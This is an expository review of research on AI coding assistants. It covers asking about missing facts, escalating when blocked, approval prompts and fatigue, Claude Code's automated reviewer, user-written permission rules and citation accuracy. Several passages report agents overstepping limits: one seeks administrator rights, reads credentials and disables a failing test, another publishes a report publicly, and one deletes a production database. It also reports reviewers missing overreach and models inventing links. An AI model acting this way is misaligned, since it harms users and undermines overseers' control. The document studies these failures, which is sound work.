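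Which question a person should answer first can also depend on what other questions are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent but its fact probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because the system will probably find A's fact in the records, leaving the person free for the third task. No priority score based on each task alone can produce this reversal. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the system knows the chance of finding each fact, so in practice the policy would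 also depend on good estimates of those chances.

### HiL-Bench and missing information

An assistant that hasn't noticed a gap won't consider whether to ask about it. It treats its assumption as a fact, which amounts to setting p at 1. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures how often assistants notice gaps by adding 1,131 "blockers" to 300 tasks from existing tests. Half the tasks involve fixing software, and half involve writing SQL database queries.

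A blocker is a gap or conflict that the assistant can't resolve by guessing or searching. Missing facts account for 42% of blockers, as in a request to count "quick pit stops" that gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones. Most blockers become visible only after work begins. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of them when it could read the SQL request but not inspect the database, compared with 61% with full access. Asking questions only at the start would therefore miss most of what an assistant needs to know.

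The assistant can put questions to a simulated person. This is another language model, which returns the missing information if a question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

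An assistant can't get a good Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five blockers and an assistant resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The April results were poor. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when the model had to decide what to ask.

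| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | SQL Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

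The test is deliberately strict. An assistant must resolve every blocker to solve a task, so finding three out of four gets no credit. The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually built on a wrong assumption. In one case, GPT-5.4 had information that a database column did not exist but wrote a query using it anyway. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but many were too broad to get a useful answer. Claude sometimes recognised that a task was impossible as written but still submitted a result.

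Training can improve this. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, the model also earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks, and the model solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of things to ask about databases. However, the evidence comes from only 30 test tasks of each kind, and the reward is lenient, since one useful question offsets three useless ones.

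Newer models have since overtaken all four in the table. In early December, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 77.33 and GPT-6 Astra 65.32 in the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, compared with 9.67 for GPT-5.4. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts. They are not strictly comparable with the April results, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33 in the ranking but scored 24 across both kinds of task in the paper. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so some models may have trained on them. The improvement is still too large to dismiss. A smaller gap between these tasks and fully specified ones probably remains, since the best models solve about 99% of the fully specified programming tasks in another Scale Labs test.

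Simulated users are also more helpful than real people. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which someone else held some of the facts. After an incorrect plan, 43% of real people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. The four models in that test were also poor at choosing what to ask. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that would make no difference.

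### Carrying on after the evidence is in

A locked folder produces an error message, so it is harder to overlook than a missing business rule, but assistants often carry on anyway. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures this with ImpasseBench, which adds twelve kinds of fault to 102 repair tasks that were otherwise solvable. Six of the faults block the repair until somebody outside helps, for example by restoring write access. Three prevent testing but still allow useful edits. Two clear up if the assistant tries again, and in the last, the reported bug is already gone. Eight models completed 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

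The researchers defined in advance what evidence an assistant needs before it stops. A single refused edit is not enough. If the assistant also sees that the administrator owns the file, or tries and fails to change the file's permissions, it can conclude that only someone with more access can help.

In 98.6% of runs that needed outside help, assistants gathered enough evidence to stop, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs continued until the steps ran out. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the evidence by step 5. It went on to retry the edit, attempt to gain administrator rights, try to read protected credentials and disable the failing test. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected in these runs came after the assistant had enough evidence to stop.

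Other tests also show a gap between recognising a reason to stop and stopping. All ten models in Pochampally's study checked with the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when acting. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents whose judgments they recorded called the results useless 97–100% of the time, yet most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions on its own. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

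### Escalation tools

One remedy is an escalation tool, a tool call that stops the work and sends a person a structured request. When Chen and colleagues added one, with instructions on when to use it, the share of blocked runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The average number of calls after the evidence was available fell from 38.9 to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request at that stage fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Even without the tool, the assistants could end a run and mark the work as unverified. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

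The effect varied widely between models. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had often run out of steps, used the tool readily. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used it, sending a request in only 19.7% of the runs that needed help. For that model, the researchers added a monitor to the harness, an ordinary program that checks for a combination of signs, such as a refused edit, a file owned by the administrator and a refused permission change. The monitor then prompts the model to review what work is still possible and supplies a partly completed request. On 102 new tasks, it raised the rate of escalation in blocked runs from 16.3% to 42.5%. Once escalation led to the removal of the fault, the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Performance on tasks without faults hardly changed.

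Giving an assistant an easy way to escalate can also make it give up too soon. In ten runs with the escalation tool, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the assistant handed over an empty patch because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Ten is few compared with the hundreds of runs that no longer ran out of steps, but needless requests could add up in a company where connections often fail briefly. For temporary faults, the instructions should require a few retries before escalation.

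Question tools for missing facts need similar support. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial harnesses in May and found that assistants rarely used the built-in question tools. Some harnesses discouraged or prevented questions once the assistant moved from planning to writing code. Stronger instructions and an additional question tool raised Codex's success on HiL-Bench tasks from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded better to an instruction that forbade it to infer answers from the existing code. A company that switches assistants can't assume that its old instructions will still work.

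Instructions work well when they spell out which actions need a person. When a written policy determined the right decision, three of the models Pochampally tested made it at least 97% of the time. This suggests explicitly listing the decisions reserved for a person, as the developer did for the voucher split. Rules that depend on accumulated evidence seem harder for models to follow. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models at best partly followed a written instruction to stop after five useless results, whereas a harness that enforced the limit made every model stop.

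### What a good hand-off contains

Stopping at the right moment is of little use if the person then has to reconstruct the work. Chen and colleagues list four things that a hand-off should contain: what is blocking the work, what the assistant has done and checked so far, what it needs from the person, and what has to be true before work can resume. For the voucher question, the refund assistant could send this:

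```
To:        the refunds manager
Blocked:   The refund code and its documentation do not say how to
           split a voucher when a customer returns part of an order.
Progress:  Reproduced the $10 refund with test data. The code takes
           the whole $20 voucher off the returned item.
           No files changed. Not checked: the payment logs, which
           this task cannot open.
Request:   Is there an existing rule? If not, please choose one.
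           For the $30 item in this $100 order:
             A. split the voucher by price             refund $24
             B. take it off the most expensive item    refund $30
             C. another rule (please describe it)
Resume:    when you have confirmed a rule for all partial returns
```

The manager can answer without reading any code, because the amounts show what each choice means for the customer. The assistant also asks whether a rule exists before asking for a new one, so the reply will settle whether it lacked a fact or needed a decision. While it waits, the assistant can prepare tests for refunds without vouchers.

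Most incomplete hand-offs in ImpasseBench fell short in their account of progress. A language model rated 3,149 hand-off requests and judged 74.1% sufficient for the recipient to act on. Nearly all the requests fully described the fault, the help needed and the condition for resuming, but 35.7% left out some of what the assistant had already changed or tested. Without that information, the recipient might repeat finished work or trust an untested patch.

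The models that escalated most often did not always write the best requests. Kimi K2.5 sent one in 82.0% of the runs that needed help, but only 52.7% of its requests were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder-30B seldom sent any, yet 86.9% of its requests were sufficient. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest rating, 92.1%, but it was also the judge. It was not told which model had written each request, though a model may still favour its own style. If requests had separate required fields for saved changes, unfinished work and test results, the harness could catch omissions more easily.

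The assistant should also check the reply against the condition for resuming, since Zhou found that people often leave out the fact that matters. If the manager writes only "$24 is right for this customer", the assistant has an amount for one order but no rule for the code. It should then ask once more, only for the missing part.

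## Approval prompts and what people do with them

The refund rule requires the harness to ask the refunds manager before the assistant edits the file that splits vouchers. Suppose the manager has chosen to split vouchers by price and the assistant has written the change. A typical prompt would ask whether to allow edit_file on refunds/voucher_split, above a block of code and two buttons. The manager doesn't read code, so their approval would add very little protection.

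### What a prompt would have to show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 production systems and found that 15 ask for approval while they work.

Most prompts for commands show the command itself, which can be hard to read. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt contained a small script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The longest command Codex wrote for such simple tasks had 330 characters. Short commands can be even harder to judge when they run a script, since the script's name reveals little about its effect.

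To judge a request, a person needs to know its effect, what it touches, whether anyone can undo it, and what the alternatives are. For the voucher change, a useful prompt might read:

```
Effect:        When a customer returns part of an order, the shop
               will split the voucher by price. The refund for the
               $30 item in the ticket becomes $24 instead of $10.
Touches:       one file in the refund code; no customer records
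Undo:          the developer can restore the old code at any time,
               but not recover refunds the shop has already paid
Alternatives:  keep the current calculation, or choose another rule
```

The manager can check this against the decision they made. Where possible, the harness should fill in these lines from the actual change and the test results. A description written by the model is less reliable because the model may have misjudged the effect or followed a planted instruction.

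The "Deny" button is ambiguous too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who refused several of Codex's requests during debugging. Codex then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the developer couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password.

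### What approval rates can and cannot show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Anthropic treats the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 990, or 99%. A reviewer who approves 970 may have caught all ten harmful requests or none. Most real requests may well be harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls made through the company's API appeared irreversible, although Claude classified the calls and the sample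 was not limited to coding.

To measure how closely people read approval prompts, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

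This is much better evidence of fatigue than the 97% figure. It may still understate how careful developers are with their own work, since the testers had no code or data of their own at risk. But low stakes alone would not explain why the testers refused less often as sessions went on. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for its automated alternative.

### Approving more and interrupting more

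Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

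Watching an agent and intervening when it goes wrong is a reasonable way to catch a misunderstanding but a poor way to stop a deletion, which may finish before anyone reacts. In a survey of 203 coding-agent users by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

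Many users have also turned prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules let any Python program run, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage. Of these, 80 involved users who had let the assistant act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that didn't give the user enough information to decide. Better wording would not have helped the first group, because they saw no prompts.

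### What developers say they do

Wu and colleagues asked how often developers approve seven types of action without close review, and found that 64% often did so for at least one type. Careful code review does not seem to carry over to approvals. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a gap that could easily be chance.

Wu and colleagues note that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or carries little risk. But 21% of developers often quickly approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files, which is harder to defend. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for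 how much and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish which came first, so it doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Diffs may give people something concrete to judge, or people who are already careful may be more likely to inspect them.

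Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Most (76.6%) looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so for requests they didn't expect. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading and approving each request "exhausting". Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

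These figures are self-reported. Although 47.7% say they read carefully, the testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. The two groups differ, which may explain some of the gap, but people may also overestimate their own attention.

### Ways to ask less often

The easiest way to reduce prompts is a **session-wide grant**, in which the user clicks "always allow" or "don't ask again". The harness then stops prompting for anything the grant covers, which removes false alarms but also the chance to catch mistakes. The scope is also hard to get right. After the one-word replacement, Codex offered to stop prompting for the command "sed -i", which can edit any file in place. A rule for the exact script would have been useless, because Codex would probably never write that script again.

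Wang and colleagues found no production system with a principled way to narrow such grants once they had grown. They say Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025 because its configuration gave it write access to production during a development task. In a smaller case, one of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns its rules from past approvals, since a person who keeps clicking "Allow" may be tired or in a hurry.

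A **sandbox** can make many prompts unnecessary by limiting what a command can reach. On 112 routine file tasks, Zhong and colleagues counted 0.4 interruptions per task for Codex, which uses a sandbox by default, against 0.9 for Claude Code, 1.3 for Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini. Their YoloFS file system also averaged 0.4. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox did not suit the work. In the 11 tasks with hidden damage, Codex's sandbox blocked the commands, but Codex then asked for permission to run them outside it, and its prompts did not show the damage.

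**Approving a plan** lets a person read and decide on one proposal instead of making many small decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read plans more critically, but they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch. A plan also can't cover what the assistant decides to do when a step fails. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Someone who had approved a plan to share the report internally would not have approved publishing it.

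### Automated review

An automated reviewer stopped that upload. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model replaces the person who would approve each action. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project don't need its review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, do, unless a narrow rule written by the user allows them.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Anthropic removes the assistant's explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

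On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let more bad actions through. Of 52 real cases Anthropic had collected in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%, or about nine.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can supply a wish the user never expressed. AmPermBench, a stress test of auto mode built around ambiguous requests, points to the same weakness. Yan (2026) reports in *Do User-Authored Permission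 Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that automated permission systems in the test missed some actions that exceeded the user's authorisation.

Wang and colleagues also argued that people have to remain in the loop, partly because in April 2026 they found no production system that left these judgments to a model alone. That reason no longer held in August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In Anthropic's test, auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the paid testers who were shown the same commands. Its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

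The other evidence is more mixed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases. The reviewer missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

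Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks that used planted instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The reviewer had almost nothing to catch, though, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without automated review and 5.83% succeeded with it.

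When auto mode blocks an action, it normally returns the refusal to the assistant, which looks for a safer way to proceed. Auto mode asks a person to decide after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Auto mode would not send the voucher edit to its reviewer, because the file is inside the project. But Claude Code applies the user's permission rules first, so a rule requiring a person to approve edits to the file would still work.

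### An experiment with rules that users write

In principle, people could avoid fatigue by making their decisions once, in plain language, before the assistant starts. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages without being asked.

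One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had already reviewed the actions, allowed eight and referred ten to the person. The third group set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Write rules first |
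|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with a model reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the required actions. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over the short session.

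The main reason is that people avoided deciding in advance. The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions they faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them.

It is less clear why they approved so many. People who would have refused an action may have already ruled it out with "never", leaving the more permissive people to answer the prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation. Even if every action settled by a rule had instead come up as a prompt and been refused, the group would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, still a higher rate than either of the other groups. Perhaps having rules in place made people feel protected, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

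Participants often acted against their own stated wishes. Of the overreach actions that came up as prompts, 56 matched examples to which participants had answered "never" before the simulated day. They approved 24 of those 56. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control did not indicate how well they were protected.

The model reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, but they approved 46% of them anyway. A good detector offers limited protection if it only produces another prompt. Auto mode may have an advantage here because it normally refuses first and involves a person only after repeated refusals.

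The experiment has clear limits. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, the four categories were broad, and the groups differed in more than who wrote the rules. Yan also recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later, without random assignment, though excluding them gave a similar result.

A real system would also have to recognise which rule applies to each tool. Yan built software that uses a language model to do this from the tool's name and description. In simulations of a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The experiment used categories that Yan had checked in advance, so these errors would be in addition to the approvals.

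### Which decisions to leave to a prompt

An approval prompt can protect a decision that comes up rarely, if it goes to someone who knows the answer and shows them the consequences. The voucher change meets these conditions. The refunds manager sees one question during the whole job, and it is about refund amounts. If the manager also had to approve every test run, the refund question might come after fifty that didn't matter.

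Frequent changes that are easy to undo don't each need a prompt. The developer can let the assistant edit the refund code, then review the combined diff before anything reaches customers. Yan suggests a short countdown for some reversible actions, after which they proceed unless the user cancels.

Other decisions need a limit fixed in advance, particularly when the answer would be the same every time or the damage would be immediate and permanent. People often know these limits already. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same of full administrator rights. Writing such a refusal down keeps a hurried click from overriding it. In Yan's simulated day, choosing "never" for private information would have blocked every unwanted read without stopping any required action, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

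Fixed limits can be too broad. The "never" rules in the experiment also blocked 11 required actions, and Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, the amount or the purpose. Auto mode also always refuses a few actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which takes more deliberate effort than clicking "Allow".

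A fixed limit is also better than an approval prompt when the prompt can't show what an action will affect. For example, if refund tests might empty another team's database and the prompt can't show this, the tests should run without access to that database.

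## Tracing answers and actions to their sources

When the assistant hands over the voucher change, it might explain that the shop splits vouchers by price and link to the returns policy as the source. But the policy doesn't mention vouchers, and the rule came from the refunds manager's reply. If the developer accepts the link, the next person who looks for the rule will search a document that doesn't contain it.

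*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) lists three purposes of scholarly citation: letting readers verify a claim, giving credit, and recording where information came from. Research on citations in AI answers has focused on verification. The refund job also needs a record of where its information came from, because someone may later ask who decided on the voucher rule.

### How a claim gets its citation

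Most assistants that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation. A search finds passages, and each goes into the model's context with a number. The model cites these numbers in its answer, and the harness turns them into links. The search can miss the right document, and the model can misread a passage, ignore it or attach the wrong number.

Systems can lose track of a source each time one model hands work to another. In a research tool called AI-Q, some models gather material and write notes, and another model turns the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tested replacing the combined notes with short extracts, each from a single page, and separately tested adding guidance on citing. With either change, the share of statements supported by their citations rose by about 5%, and the quality of the report was not significantly affected.

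A model that cites while it writes has the passages in its input but is not forced to use them. Other systems attach sources after the model has written the answer, using software to find documents that agree with each sentence. This works on any text, including human writing. However, a document found afterwards was not the basis for the sentence, and a search for agreement may miss documents that disagree.

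Exact quotations make an answer easier to check because ordinary code can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, though not that they mean what the answer implies. Quotation works best when one passage states the whole fact. The evidence for the refund fault is spread across a ticket, a code file and a test result, so no single quotation would establish it.

Models can also cite from memory, which is much less reliable. *CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier studies in which models invented at least 86% of such references. Its method trains a model to associate facts with document titles and lets it cite only titles from a known list, so the model can't invent a document, although it can still choose the wrong one.

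### Citation recall and precision

Two measures describe how well an answer's citations support it. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose the refund assistant gives the developer this four-sentence answer:

| Statement | Citations | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
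| The customer returned a $30 item and received $10. | Ticket | Yes |
| The code takes the whole $20 voucher off the returned item. | Code file; test result | Yes, both do |
| The shop splits vouchers by price. | Returns policy | No, it doesn't mention vouchers |
| The refund should have been $24. | None | No citation |

Two of the four statements have full support, and three of the four citations are good:

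citation recall = 2 / 4 = 50%

citation precision = 3 / 4 = 75%

An evaluation needs both precision and recall, because an assistant could raise its precision by citing only the easiest statements, or its recall by attaching every document it has to every sentence. The results also depend on how the evaluator divides the text into statements. If the first sentence counted as two statements, one about the return and one about the payment, recall would rise to 3/5, or 60%.

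Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. The third and fourth statements are correct, given the manager's decision, but they count against the answer because the developer can't confirm them from the citations. Both measures would reach 100% if the answer cited the manager's reply instead of the policy, and cited both that reply and the order for the last statement.

### Links to sources that do not exist

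The easiest failure to detect is a citation to something that doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the links didn't work. The study counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this test, the systems had invented 3–13% of their links. The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed.

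The fix for a dead link depends on why it is dead. If the page has gone offline, the system needs a fresher search index or an archived copy. An invented address suggests that the model wrote a plausible link without retrieving the page. In the tests, every dead link from four of OpenAI's search models appeared to be invented, while about 65% of those from OpenAI's deep research agent pointed to pages that had once existed.

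The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search models. The Google agent gave about 113 links per question, yet it had the highest rate of invented links of the ten.

A link checker corrects most broken links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each address, the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed the test. In that case, the harness could remove them.

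Automated checks also make mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to a source. When the software read the references from PDF files, lost spaces broke real identifiers, and it mistook pieces of tables for references to missing works.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

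A wrong citation is harder to notice when its link works. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real paper, but 15.9% of the working citations led to a paper that didn't support the claim. A language model judged whether the papers supported the claims, and a model from a different family put the unsupported rate at 10.6%. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine and named the correct trial, but the identifier it gave led to an eye study.

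Larger audits cover news and web searches. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Two other studies examined AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used trending searches from March and April, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 realistic health questions submitted in September.

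| Audit | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU | 2,709 news answers from mid-2025 | 31% had a significant sourcing problem |
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in AI Overviews | 11.0% lacked support from the cited pages |
| Jeong | Citations by biomedical research agents | 15.9% of working citations led to the wrong paper |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews on health | About 43% lacked support from the cited pages |

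The news figure counts answers rather than individual citations, and it includes answers with no sources. Gemini accounted for much of it, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The assistants have changed since then. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the first and second rounds.

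Two studies of the same Google product in the same year found very different rates. Health questions are probably harder, and these averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search. Xu and colleagues also split each summary into small claims, whereas Agnoli and colleagues judged whole statements, which can fail because of one unsupported detail. Both studies used software to compare claims with sources. Agnoli and colleagues found that their software often missed support that human readers could see, so they adjusted their estimate.

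The unit of measurement matters in other medical studies too. SourceCheckup, an automated evaluation published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and that nearly half of the model's responses contained at least one such statement. The second figure is more relevant to someone who needs the whole answer to be reliable.

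Agnoli and colleagues also graded the health summaries against criteria written by physicians and found no relation between a summary's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. A summary can correctly cite a page that is wrong, or give correct advice with the wrong link. The summaries also tended to be incomplete, earning only 21.6% of the available points for completeness, and good citations can't help a reader notice a missing warning. Summaries for high-risk questions, where mistakes could do more harm, were more likely to have no citations at all (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

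### Correct sources that the model did not use

A citation can fully support a statement and still be unfaithful, because the model got the statement from somewhere else. Suppose an assistant answers from memory that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, then cites a document that happens to agree. This doesn't matter to a reader who wants only the fact. But if an assistant keeps citing a document it isn't using, correcting an error in that document won't stop the assistant from repeating the error.

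The text alone doesn't show this, so an audit that compares statements with sources can't detect it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss instead examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it simple questions, such as the one about Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. The model tended to follow its answer with an opening bracket, the start of a citation, when the document was useful, and to end the sentence when it was irrelevant.

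The researchers then used a technique called activation patching. As a model processes text, it computes internal values called activations, layer by layer. Copying some of these from one run into the other shows which ones affect the citation. Each test receives a score:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how much more likely the model is to output the bracket than the full stop. If the value is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one, and a patch raises the second value to −2, the score is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25, meaning the patch has restored a quarter of the difference.

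Many parts of the network contributed to the citation. Disrupting a single part could remove more than 60% of the effect, but no single part could restore most of it. Early layers appeared to match a name in the document with the same name in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation.

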